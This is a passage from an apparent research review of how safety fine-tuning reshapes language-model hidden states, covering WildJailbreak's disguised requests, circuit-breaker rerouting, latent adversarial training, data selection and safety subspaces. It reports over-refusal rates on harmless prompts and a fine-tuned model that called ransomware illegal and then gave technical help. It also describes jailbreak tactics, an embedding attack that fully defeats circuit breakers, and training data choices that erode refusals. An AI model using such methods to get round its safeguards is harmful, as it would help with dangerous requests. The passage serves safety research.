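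The result on needless refusals did not hold in this experiment. In one version, the safety data consisted only of openly harmful requests with refusals, presumably 50,000 of them among 300,000 general examples. Both the number and the share were higher than in Bianchi and colleagues' largest set. Yet the model refused only 10.4% of harmless XSTest questions, compared with 8.4% for a model with no safety data. The two studies selected questions and judged responses differently, but the gap between their results is very wide. Needless refusals probably depend a good deal on the general data, which may include sensitive-sounding questions that deserve an answer.

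Having many examples also helps little if the responses are poor. When the researchers added older public safety collections to the general data, the model answered 66.0% of openly harmful requests, up from 59.1% with no safety data. They suspect that these collections were unsuitable because they label the better of two responses, which can still be bad.

### Disguised requests and harmless look-alikes

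Adversarial safety data pairs a disguised harmful request with a safe response. The same project produced WildJailbreak, which supplied the openly harmful requests in Chopra's Gemma experiment. To make the disguised requests, the researchers extracted about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics from real chat logs and grouped them into 5,700 clusters. Language models then rewrote each plain harmful request using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Each disguised request kept the refusal written for the plain one, so both versions train the model to give the same response.

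WildJailbreak also contains harmless requests that resemble both kinds. Some mention sensitive topics, and others have the elaborate form of a jailbreak. The table shows the results of adding different parts of the collection to the 300,000 general examples. Lower numbers mean that the model answered fewer harmful requests in the first three columns of figures, and that it refused fewer harmless ones in the last two.

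| Safety data | Plain harmful, answered | Disguised harmful, answered | Jailbreaks from another source, answered | Plain look-alikes, refused | Disguised look-alikes, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Plain harmful and look-alikes | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Disguised harmful | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 54.8% |
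| Disguised harmful and look-alikes | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| All harmful | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |

Training on plain harmful requests taught the model to refuse them but did little against disguised ones. Training on disguised requests generalized somewhat better, but the model still answered a fifth to a third of plain harmful requests. This is odd if disguised requests are just harder versions of plain ones, since a model that can refuse the harder version should also refuse the easier one.

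The look-alikes help explain this result. A model that saw disguised requests only with refusals also refused more than half of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it had apparently learned to refuse the style. That works on the disguised test requests, which came from the same process as the training data, but it doesn't help with plain requests or with jailbreaks written in another style. Once the training data included harmless requests in the same style, the model could no longer rely on style alone. The share of jailbreaks from another source that it answered fell from 44.3% to 16.0%, even though the look-alikes contain no refusals. Some of this improvement may have come from more safety data overall, because leaving out a category presumably left fewer examples.

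*WildTeaming at Scale* reports that every training mix without harmless look-alikes causes needless refusals. The table supports this for disguised requests, but not for plain harmful data alone, where both refusal rates stay within about two points of those for the model trained without safety data.

Training a model to refuse a style could change its hidden states differently from training it to refuse harm. Researchers cannot distinguish these changes by comparing only plain harmful and plain harmless inputs. With inputs covering all four combinations of harm and disguise, they could check at each layer whether training had increased the distance between harmful and harmless requests, or between disguised and plain ones.

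### Representation rerouting

Supervised safety data specifies a response and leaves the hidden states free to change in any way that produces it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead set the training target on the hidden states. Their method, representation rerouting, compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Let $h$ be the frozen copy's hidden state at a chosen layer and $h'$ the trained model's. The two loss terms are

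$$L_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h(x_s),\,h'(x_s))\big), \qquad L_r = \|h(x_r)-h'(x_r)\|_2.$$

The first term applies to texts $x_s$ that contain harmful answers. It falls to zero once the new hidden state is at right angles to the original, and the maximum stops training from pushing any further. The second term applies to harmless texts $x_r$ and penalises any movement at all. The total loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

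$$L = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r.$$

Training therefore begins almost entirely with the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

The first term requires a drastic change to the hidden state. In the earlier four-input example, erasing the harmfulness coordinate turned (10, 1) into (10, 0), which still has a cosine of 0.995 with the original, so it would incur almost the full penalty. To bring the loss to zero, training has to move the vector somewhere like (−1, 10), which also scrambles the language coordinate. The method makes the whole hidden state useless to the later layers that would have continued the harmful answer, rather than removing a concept of harm.

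Zou and colleagues applied it to two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2. They used the hidden states at layers 10 and 20 and trained low-rank adapters in all layers up to the 20th. Training took 150 steps with a batch size of 16, about 20 minutes on one GPU. *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) counts 4,994 examples in the project's released harmful set. If each step used 16 harmful examples, the run used 2,400, about half the set.

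Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so its hidden states on a request followed by a harmful answer might partly represent a refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and kept only the harmful answers in the training text. They also included refusals among the texts whose hidden states should stay the same. Without those refusals, the model resisted attacks slightly better but lost some of its general ability.

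The average success rate over ten tests, including direct requests, fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama 3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral. Llama 3's score on a conversation benchmark fell only from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, but its refusal rate on ordinary user requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

The researchers also compared the model's hidden states before and after training, using a harmful answer whose opening words they had supplied. At layer 5, the cosine hardly changed. From layer 10 onwards it changed greatly, and the vectors often became much longer, which the first loss term does not prevent. The adapters could have changed the earlier layers too, so this depth profile mostly reflects where the researchers applied the loss. It differs from the rising profile of ordinary fine-tuning because the training objective is different.

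A small dataset can therefore change representations a lot. A run of 150 steps can turn hidden states on harmful text towards a right angle with their original direction, if the loss rewards this. In Chopra's supervised run on 2,000 safety examples, the raw cosine at layer 22 was still 0.980. The models and texts differ, so the size of the gap isn't meaningful, but the form of the loss clearly matters at least as much as the number of examples.

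Zou and colleagues achieved much of rerouting's protection without changing the model. They trained a probe to recognise harmful answers from the original model's hidden states, and stopped the response whenever the probe detected one. Across five tests on Llama 3, this cut the average attack success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. The original hidden states therefore already contained a usable signal that an answer was harmful. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the attacks were not designed to fool it.

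A later test contradicted the strongest claims for rerouting. One of the original attacks adjusted the numerical vectors that enter the first layer, without requiring them to correspond to real words. It succeeded in 9.6% of cases against Llama 3 and 15.7% against Mistral. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to this kind of attack and reached 100%. Ordinary chatbot users cannot supply such inputs, and Schwinn cautions that the finding may not carry over directly to more realistic attacks. But it does show that, although training had moved the hidden states that harmful text normally produces, other inputs could still lead the rerouted models to the same harmful answers.

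### Narrow subjects and narrow wording

In the rerouting project, Zou and colleagues also tested the effect of narrow data directly. They divided their harmful examples into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model resisted attacks well in its own category, and its resistance in the others depended largely on how similar they were to its training data. Training on the broad category of harmful and illegal activities generalized better than training on the narrow category of cybercrime.

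This suggests that rerouting does not act on a single general representation of harm. If it did, examples of cybercrime would protect against fraud nearly as well as examples of fraud. This interpretation seems to conflict with Maruyama and Pace's finding that the directions for seven harm categories shifted in nearly the same way during Olmo 3's fine-tuning. But their finding concerns the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, whereas rerouting changes the whole hidden state, including features specific to subjects such as cybercrime. Supervised refusals might therefore carry over between subjects better than rerouting does. Testing this would require repeating the six-category experiment with ordinary refusals.

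Safety data can be narrow in wording as well as subject. Bianchi and colleagues trained one model on safety questions and another on the same questions rephrased as instructions. The model trained on questions complied with unsafe instructions more often, although the content was the same. Even a model trained without safety data gave safe responses when asked its opinion of a hateful claim, but wrote an argument for the claim when instructed to. A few hundred examples in one format may therefore teach a model to refuse requests in that format more than requests for that content. This resembles what happened with the disguised requests, and it can distort a similarity score in the same way if all the comparison inputs share the training format.

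### Training against the model's own failures

The disguised requests in WildJailbreak use tactics that had worked on an earlier model, but the researchers did not choose them for making the model in training fail. Adversarial training in the strict sense searches for new failures as the model changes. This takes a lot of computation when the search has to find actual words. R2D2, one such method, needs about 6,600 times as much as training on refusals alone.

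Latent adversarial training searches among the hidden states instead, where small numerical adjustments replace the search for words. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use examples that each contain a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$. Let $f$ be the part of the model below a chosen layer, $g$ the part above it, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss on a given response. The method first looks for the disturbance $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer most probable, within a limit $\epsilon$ on its length:

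$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

It then holds this disturbance in place and updates the weights to make the refusal more probable:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big).$$

The training target here is still a refusal, and training has to find hidden states and later weights that produce it despite the disturbance. Rerouting instead sets a target for the hidden states themselves.

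Suppose a later layer triggers a refusal whenever the second coordinate is positive, and that coordinate is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. A disturbance of up to 2.5 can lower a harmful request to −1.5, so the model complies. Lowering the refusal threshold below −1.5 would stop the attack, but the model would then refuse harmless requests too, which training on ordinary conversations discourages. Training could instead raise the coordinate for harmful requests from 1 to 4, so that the strongest disturbance leaves it at 1.5. In this example, training enlarges an existing distinction and leaves the knowledge behind the harmful answer intact.

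Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the hidden states at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit for each layer, and only at the tokens of the request. They chose four evenly spaced layers because attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one, so the choice doesn't identify where the model represents harm. The method needed nine times as much computation as refusal training, but a small fraction of what R2D2 needs. Pandey and colleagues counted 4,948 examples in the released harmful set.

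Before training, harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded 19.6% of the time, averaged over six tests, one of which made the request directly. The rate fell to 6.0% after refusal training and to 1.8% after the full adversarial method. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 63.8% before training, 63.9% after refusal training and 61.3% after the full method. The full method disturbed the input vectors as well as the deeper layers, so these figures do not isolate the deeper layers' contribution. A comparison on Llama-2-7B-chat does isolate it, and disturbing the deeper layers gave the best average robustness.

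Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that their method is better at removing the internal mechanisms behind harmful behaviour. Lower success rates are equally compatible with that explanation and with the larger distinction in the example. To test between them, one could measure the distance between harmful and harmless requests at each layer before and after training, then compare the change with that from refusal training on the same examples. If the method mainly enlarges distinctions, the distance should grow more under adversarial training than under refusal training.

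### Choosing examples by their hidden states

Researchers can also use hidden states to predict which training examples will affect safety. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* does this with the layer in each model that had the largest effect on refusals. The method takes a set of harmful requests and computes two average hidden states at that layer, $\bar r_{\text{unsafe}}$ when harmful answers follow and $\bar r_{\text{safe}}$ when refusals do. Each candidate training example, with hidden state $r$, then receives the score

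$$s = \cos(r,\bar r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r,\bar r_{\text{safe}}).$$

The researchers scored the examples in two general instruction sets, Alpaca and Dolly, and fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on the 1,000 with the highest scores. The table shows how often the models then answered harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Alpaca, random | Alpaca, highest scores | Dolly, random | Dolly, highest scores |
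|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 9.5% | 15.0% | 35.5% | 39.3% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.5% | 18.5% | 39.0% | 51.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.0% | 11.0% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 86.5% |

Every fine-tuned model was trained on the same number of examples, so the large differences must come from the choice of examples. That choice can also favor safety, as when Llama 3.1 answered none of the harmful requests after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples. General data may therefore contain examples that act as safety data even though nobody labelled them that way. Similarly, *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that filtering refusals out of its general instruction set raised the share of plain harmful requests that the model answered from 20.8% to 59.1%.

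The selected examples differ from random ones in length and format as well as content. For Llama 3.1, the highest-scoring Alpaca responses averaged 349 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset, so a thousand of them contain about two and a half times as much response text as a thousand random ones. Point-by-point lists made up 87% of them. The researchers suggest that long lists disrupt a model's tendency to answer harmful requests with a short refusal. A stricter test of the method would compare the selected examples with random ones of the same length and format.

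They also examined the hidden states of harmful requests after fine-tuning. In the Llama models, fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring examples changed these states little, while fine-tuning on the highest-scoring examples changed them markedly. This links the choice of data to the change in representation more directly than success rates can. But they measured only the layer that the method used to choose the examples, so the result doesn't show whether other layers changed as much.

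Pandey and colleagues studied the same question by comparing whole datasets. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six of them, then attacked each model in three ways. On average, the attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time against the original model. This rose to only 20.0–21.7% after training on general instructions, engineering, law or cybersecurity. The percentages are consistent with a test of 80 requests, in which case even the largest increase would be two or three more successes per attack.

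The other two datasets were the harmful sets from the latent adversarial training and rerouting projects, and the model learned to give the harmful answers in them. The success rate rose to 42.5% with the first and 61.7% with the second. The same harmful answers can therefore make a model much safer or much less safe, depending on the loss. The two sets are almost the same size (4,948 and 4,994 examples), but the answers in the rerouting set are about three times as long, so response length may account for part of the difference, as with the filtering method.

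To follow the hidden states during training, Pandey and colleagues compared each checkpoint with the one 50 steps earlier:

$$\Delta(t) = 1-\cos(h_t,\,h_{t-50}).$$

$\Delta$ measures how fast the hidden state is turning, not how far it has turned since training began. If the state turns by 5 degrees between checkpoints, $\Delta$ is about 0.004. Eighteen such turns in the same direction would leave the state at right angles to where it started, while turns that alternate in direction would never take it more than 5 degrees away, but the values of $\Delta$ would be the same in both cases. The values declined as training went on, so the models' hidden states were changing more slowly, but the total change can't be calculated from these values.

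The study also reports that toxic prompts in the training data make a model more vulnerable mainly by increasing this drift. The statistical support is weaker than it looks. For instance, response length has a correlation of 0.714 with attack success (p = 0.0009). That p-value corresponds to 18 observations, which suggests the analysis counted the three attacks on each of six models as independent. With one observation for each of the six datasets, the same correlation would have a p-value above 0.1.

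### The missing experiment on volume

The studies closest to the question each leave out part of what it requires.

| Study | Amount of safety data | What it measured | Starting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 0 to 2,000 examples | Responses | Pretrained |
| *WildTeaming at Scale* | 0 to 60,000 examples | Responses | Pretrained |
| Chopra | One run of 2,000, with checkpoints | Hidden states at three layers | Instruction-tuned |
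| Zou and colleagues | Fixed at 150 steps | Responses, and hidden states on a few texts | Instruction-tuned |

None of these studies trains models on different amounts of safety data and then compares each layer with the same layer in the pretrained model. So we cannot learn from them whether 60,000 safety examples replace more of the pretrained representations than 600 do, or at which layers.

Bianchi and colleagues could have saved their models' hidden states and compared them with those of the pretrained LLaMA. This experiment would not need much computing power, since they trained each model on two workstation GPUs. A more careful version would also separate the number of different safety examples from how often each one appears. With 625 updates and six safety examples in every batch, a model trains on 3,750 safety examples in total, counting repeats. One run could use 3,750 different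 examples and another could use 100 that each appear 37 or 38 times, with the same number of updates and the same share of safety data in both.

A control run would fill those six places in each batch with general examples. General fine-tuning also changes the layers, so the safety run's distance from the pretrained model would mostly reflect the other 122 examples in the batch. Comparing the safety run directly with the control at each layer would be more useful, because two models can be equally far from their shared start and still have moved in different directions.

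The comparison inputs should include harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and disguised form, with separate scores for the last token of the request. With plain requests, the change in the hidden states may level off after a few hundred examples, as it seemed to in Chopra's run. Disguised requests and their look-alikes are much more varied, and if the model has to respond to their content instead of their style, the change may keep growing for tens of thousands of examples.

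## Whether a larger change in representations means a larger change in behaviour

The layer that safety data changes most may not be the source of the model's new refusals. If layer 20 changed most, many researchers would conclude that the refusals come from layer 20. This assumes that training acted where the hidden states moved furthest, and that the new behaviour depends on the largest change. Both assumptions can be false, even in a model with only three layers.

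Suppose each hidden state has two coordinates. The output projection turns a positive first coordinate into a refusal and ignores the second. Before fine-tuning, the first coordinate was −1 for a harmful request, so the model complied. Fine-tuning makes layer 1 add 2 to the first coordinate and layer 3 add 10 to the second. Layer 2 keeps its old weights, and every layer passes on what it receives.

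| Layer | Change the layer itself adds | Total change in the hidden state | Distance moved | Response with the layer's old weights restored | Response with the old hidden state put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | complies | complies |
| 2 | none | (2, 0) | 2 | refuses | complies |
| 3 | (0, 10) | (2, 10) | 10.2 | refuses | complies |

The hidden state changed most at layer 3, but nothing that layer 3 added affects the response. It changed as much at layer 2 as at layer 1, although training did not modify layer 2 itself. The last two columns show the results of two tests of whether a layer matters, and the results differ for layers 2 and 3. One test restores the hidden state from before fine-tuning, which also undoes every change that earlier layers contributed to it.

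### What changes and what the task depends on

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared the two quantities in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned all the weights of each model on six datasets for non-safety tasks, two each for classifying sentiment, answering questions about a passage and translating English into French.

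They measured change with CKA between the hidden states before and after fine-tuning, and with the KL divergence between attention patterns, which describe how much each token draws on the others. For importance they used edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between a model's components. It runs the fine-tuned model on an ordinary input $x$ and on a corrupted version $x'$, in which a mask might replace the words that express sentiment. The score of a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

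$$S_{u\to v} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x)\cdot\big(a_v(x)-a_v(x')\big)\big]\Big|.$$

The difference in brackets is the change in $v$'s input when $u$ receives the corrupted text. The gradient measures how strongly that input affects $\mathcal{L}$, the margin of the right answer over the best wrong one. A difference of 10 multiplied by a gradient of 0 gives a score of 0, while a difference of 1 with a gradient of 3 gives a score of 3. Li and colleagues took the 400 highest-scoring connections and added up their scores in each layer.

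The hidden states, compared using CKA, changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network in every model and on every task, which matches the rising profile in Billa's experiments. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, and many layers contributed almost nothing. Li and colleagues summarise the spread with an entropy that is 1 when all layers contribute equally and 0 when a single layer contributes everything. This entropy was between 0.40 and 0.74 for importance, and higher for the change in attention. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important ones, and Li and colleagues call the relation between change and importance weak. They give no correlation coefficient, so this conclusion rests on comparing charts.

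The scores are only estimates, so the researchers checked them by replacing the values carried by the 400 chosen connections with values from the corrupted input. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The large drop for random connections suggests that this test is only a rough way to tell which connections matter.

The total amount of change also did not reliably predict how much a model learned. Attention changed far more in Llama-3.2-1B, with average divergences of about 7 to 10, than in Llama-2-7B, where they stayed below about 1. Yet Llama-2-7B improved more on SST-2, by 96% relative to its starting score, compared with 22% for Llama-3.2-1B. On SQuAD, Llama-3.2-1B improved more, by 418% compared with 81%. These relative gains depend a lot on how low each model's starting score was.

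The main limitation is that edge attribution measures what the fine-tuned model uses for a task, which may differ from what fine-tuning contributed. If the pretrained model already relied on layer 5 to recognise sentiment, layer 5 can keep a high score without changing. The mismatch therefore shows that a task can depend heavily on layers that changed little, but the layers that changed most might still account for the improvement.

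Li and colleagues also studied why learning one task damages another. They report that the damage tends to be greater when the two tasks share more important connections, although the 24 pairs of percentages they list for Llama-2-7B have a correlation of about −0.3. They then froze the important components that two tasks shared and trained the remaining weights on the first task. In all nine cases, performance on the second task was between 2% and 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

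This suggests that the shared components matter for the second task, but the experiment didn't compare freezing them with freezing equally many random components, and freezing any large part of a model should limit the damage. The experiment also didn't test the most-changed layers. A follow-up could freeze those layers in one run and the most important layers in another, then compare how well the model learns the first task.

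### A case where the most-changed layer seems to matter

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the most altered layer of a model affected its behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on bad medical advice, after which it recommended urgent care less often for 93 emergencies. The most altered layer, where CKA was lowest, was the third-to-last. CKA varied across layers in nearly the same way with reworded prompts and with other random seeds.

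They then replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state at that layer with the original model's while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers. The share of emergencies for which it recommended urgent care rose by 11.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 20.4). Putting the fine-tuned model's hidden state into the original model lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 points. Replacing the hidden state at the third layer had no significant effect.

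As a control, the researchers trained a second model on correct medical advice with the same settings. Its rate of urgent-care recommendations did not change significantly, so medical fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the harm.

However, the replacement experiment tests the hidden state, as in the last column of the three-layer example, rather than the layer's own contribution. The third-to-last hidden state contains the changes from nearly all the layers below it, while the third contains those from only the first few. The results are consistent with a harmful change anywhere between these two points. Ciaperoni and colleagues could locate it more precisely by restoring the weights of one layer at a time, as Liu and colleagues did with blocks of five. The layer with the lowest CKA also had the greatest effect, but the experiment compared only two depths, and the later one was much more likely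 to have the greater effect whatever its CKA, because its hidden state contains more of the changes.

### Change that is specific to harmful requests

Much of the change in representations during fine-tuning is unrelated to safety, so the harmful-to-harmless ratio of CKA distances (1 − CKA) from *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* might be a better guide to changes in behaviour than the total change in representations.

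The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning, none of which contained harmful content. Even so, the 3-billion-parameter model then fulfilled 20.3% of 300 harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%. The rate did not rise in two runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, and Gemma 3 4B fulfilled fewer harmful requests after similar training.

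| Model and layer (counting from 0) | CKA distance, harmful | CKA distance, harmless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, layer 6 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 2.21 |
| 3B, layer 23 | 0.181 | 0.080 | 2.27 |
| 3B, layer 35 (last) | 0.541 | 0.528 | 1.02 |
| 7B, layer 17 | 0.220 | 0.147 | 1.50 |
| 7B, layer 24 | 0.263 | 0.377 | 0.70 |
| 7B, layer 27 (last) | 0.326 | 0.424 | 0.77 |

The last layer changed most in both models, but in the 3B model it changed almost equally on harmful and harmless requests, and in the 7B model it changed more on harmless ones. The ratio of change on harmful requests to change on harmless ones is highest in lower layers, which would not stand out in a plot of how much each layer changed. Layer 6 of the 3B model also has a high ratio, but the researchers treat it as noise because it comes from two very small distances. That is reasonable, though CKA can miss small changes that matter.

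They tested whether the high-ratio layers matter by restricting how those layers could change during the reasoning training. At each layer $\ell$, they computed a safety direction $\hat s_\ell$, the unit vector from the average hidden state after a compliant answer to the average after a refusal. The displacement along it is

$$d_\ell = (h'_\ell - h_\ell)\cdot \hat s_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ are the hidden states before and after fine-tuning. A negative value means a move towards compliance. They added the average of $d_\ell^2$ over a chosen set of layers to the training loss, with a weight of 0.5.

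| Model | Layers with the penalty | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | none | 20.3% |
| 3B | 20–26 (highest ratios) | 18.7% |
| 3B | 20–21 | 14.3% |
| 3B | 19–32 | 10.0% |
| 7B | none | 25.3% |
| 7B | 15–19 (highest ratios) | 11.3% |
| 7B | 15–23 | 19.3% |

In the 7B model, penalising displacement in the layers with the highest ratios was enough to restore safety. In the 3B model it made little difference, even though the average displacement in those layers fell close to zero. Later layers still moved as far as before, and safety returned only when the penalty covered them too. So preventing change in the layers that look most specific to safety doesn't necessarily prevent the change in behaviour.

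Even this comparison is uncertain, because each result seems to come from a single training run. When layers 19–32 of the 3B model were penalised, penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 gave harmful rates of 10.3%, 18.0% and 10.0%. There is no obvious reason for the middle value to be so much worse. If runs vary this much by chance, the differences between sets of layers could be partly chance too. No experiment penalised only the layers with low ratios, which would be the most direct control.

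The study also correlates each request's displacement with the change in its harmfulness score. Among the requests whose score changed, about a third of the total, the correlation was 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. The paper takes this to mean that requests that moved further from safety received more harmful answers. But positive displacement means a move towards refusal, so a positive correlation would imply the opposite, unless the researchers subtracted the later score from the earlier one, which the paper doesn't specify.

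### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A fine-tuned model can represent harm as well as it did before but no longer act on it. Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and a later layer triggers a refusal whenever the coordinate is above 0. If fine-tuning raises that threshold to 2, the model stops refusing, even though the hidden states entering that layer are unchanged. A probe for harm on those hidden states would still be perfectly accurate, and the CKA between them and the original ones would be 1.

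The two probes in the reasoning study seem to show something similar, since the harm probe stayed at about 0.98 while the refusal probe fell to chance. The researchers conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it.

However, the fall in the second probe is less dramatic than it looks. Before fine-tuning, the 3B model refused about 91% of the harmful requests, so always guessing "refuse" was already right 91% of the time. At the first layer where the probe beat this baseline, it did so by 0.923 to 0.917, or about two requests in 300. After fine-tuning, the model refused only about 80%, so the baseline itself dropped by about 11 points. Much of the fall in accuracy could come from this change in the mix of responses, without any loss of information in the hidden states. (The paper's introduction describes the refusal rate as falling to chance, but its own results show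 that the models still refused most harmful requests.)

The probe's position also matters, because it reads the last token of the request, before the model has written anything. After the reasoning training, the 3B model began 46% of its responses to harmful requests with a long chain of reasoning, and the 7B model began 60% that way. About 40% of the responses with long reasoning were harmful, compared with 2% to 4% of the others. When a model reasons for several hundred words, its answer may now be determined at a later token than the one the probe reads. A probe at the end of the reasoning could check this.

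The 14B model's results are consistent with this explanation. After the same kind of training, it almost never wrote such reasoning, its refusals did not weaken, and the probe for refusal became slightly more accurate.

The 0.98 accuracy for harm also calls for caution. The harmful requests came from a safety test and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so the probe could have relied on differences in topic or wording, as in the experiments of Zhou, Yu and colleagues. The researchers also trained a new probe for each model, so the information may have moved.

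The models' reasoning is better evidence that they still recognised harm. Of the harmful responses that included reasoning, 67% mentioned a safety or ethical concern before helping. In one case, the 7B model wrote that ransomware is illegal and that it shouldn't help create any, then suggested that the user might just be curious and gave technical details.

### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

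Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a set of directions that safety training changes and that the model uses for nothing else. They tested five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters and concluded that there is no such subspace. If there were one, developers could protect it during later training and let the other directions change.

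They began with the weights. For each weight matrix, they took the difference between the pretrained model and its aligned version, or between the pretrained model and a copy they had trained on safe responses. They found the main directions of this difference and used the top $k$ as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the safer model further, on mathematics problems or on harmful answers. If $\Delta$ is the resulting weight change and $P_k$ is the projection onto the candidate subspace, the share of the change inside it is

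$$\mathcal{E}_k = \frac{\|P_k\Delta\|_F^2}{\|\Delta\|_F^2}.$$

For both mathematics and harmful training, this share grew steadily with $k$ and was about the same as for random subspaces. A quarter of the directions contained about a quarter of the change, so the change was not concentrated in the directions that alignment had changed most.

Next, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* kept only the part of the change inside the subspace and tested the model. The top alignment directions generally preserved more of both the gain in mathematics and the increase in harmfulness than random directions did. According to the abstract, the subspaces that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour. More precisely, the experiments showed that the same directions strengthen the effects of both useful and harmful training.

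The top alignment directions and random ones sometimes gave similar scores. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.80 before harmful training and 4.07 after it. With three quarters of the directions kept, the score was 3.66 for the top alignment directions and 3.56 for random ones. In the smallest Qwen model, a random selection of the alignment directions gave a higher score than the top ones (1.92 against 1.90).

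They also tried the reverse, which is closer to what a defence would do. They trained on mathematics problems mixed with some harmful examples and removed the part of the weight change inside the candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy in mathematics, and removing the top directions reduced harmfulness no more than removing random ones. The conclusion was the same for individual layers and for a model whose safety training used only DPO.

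A further test compared the main directions of different weight changes. With $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ as orthonormal bases of two subspaces that have $k_V$ and $k_W$ dimensions, the overlap is

$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\|Q_V^\top Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}.$$

The overlap between two subspaces is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. If safety had its own subspace, the changes from alignment and harmful training should overlap strongly, because they push safety in opposite directions. In the main comparison, however, harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training. When models were trained only on safe responses, that training also overlapped most with mathematics training.

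This is good evidence against a large subspace used only for safety, but weak evidence against a small one. Suppose each weight change has 100 main directions. Safety training and harmful training might share 40 general directions and one that controls refusals, for an overlap of 0.41. Mathematics training and harmful training might share 45 general directions, for an overlap of 0.45. The second overlap is larger, even though only the first pair shares the direction that controls refusals.

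The hidden-state test has a similar weakness. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of hidden states on mathematics problems and on two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics. But sets of hidden states can have the same main directions and still be easy to separate. In the four-input example, the harmful requests are (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and the harmless ones are (10, −1) and (−10, −1). Both pairs vary mainly along the language coordinate, so their overlap is 1, yet the sign of the second coordinate separates them perfectly. The paper shows that the main directions overlap, which is not enough to conclude that safety is "not linearly separable."

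### Reconciling the evidence for a refusal direction

Du, Li and colleagues almost eliminated refusals in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct by removing a single direction from its hidden states. This is consistent with the results on subspaces, because a direction can control refusals even if the model also uses it for other things and it isn't among the main directions of a weight change.

The starting checkpoint may also explain part of the disagreement. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained a pretrained model on safe responses, it had to learn both to answer requests and to answer them safely. The largest weight changes may mostly reflect learning to answer requests. Jain and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model and found that safety training changed the weights differently from further instruction training.

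The penalty in the reasoning study restricts change along one direction per layer, instead of a large share of the weight change. In the 7B model, harmful responses fell below their original level, while scores on graduate-level science questions fell from 35.7% to 31.3% and scores on one set of competition problems rose from 10.8% to 15.0%. If repeated runs give similar results, developers can protect safety with less loss of other abilities than the subspace experiments suggest, even though most of what changes in training is shared with those abilities.

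A fairer comparison would apply both approaches to the same instruction-tuned checkpoint and training data. Researchers could block changes along the refusal direction in one run, the top alignment directions in another, and a random direction in a third. If only blocking the refusal direction preserved refusals without reducing what the model learned, safety would depend on a small, partly separate direction that researchers miss when they compare only the largest changes. If blocking it reduced learning as much as it preserved refusals, the case for entanglement would be much stronger.

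## How later fine-tuning undoes safety training

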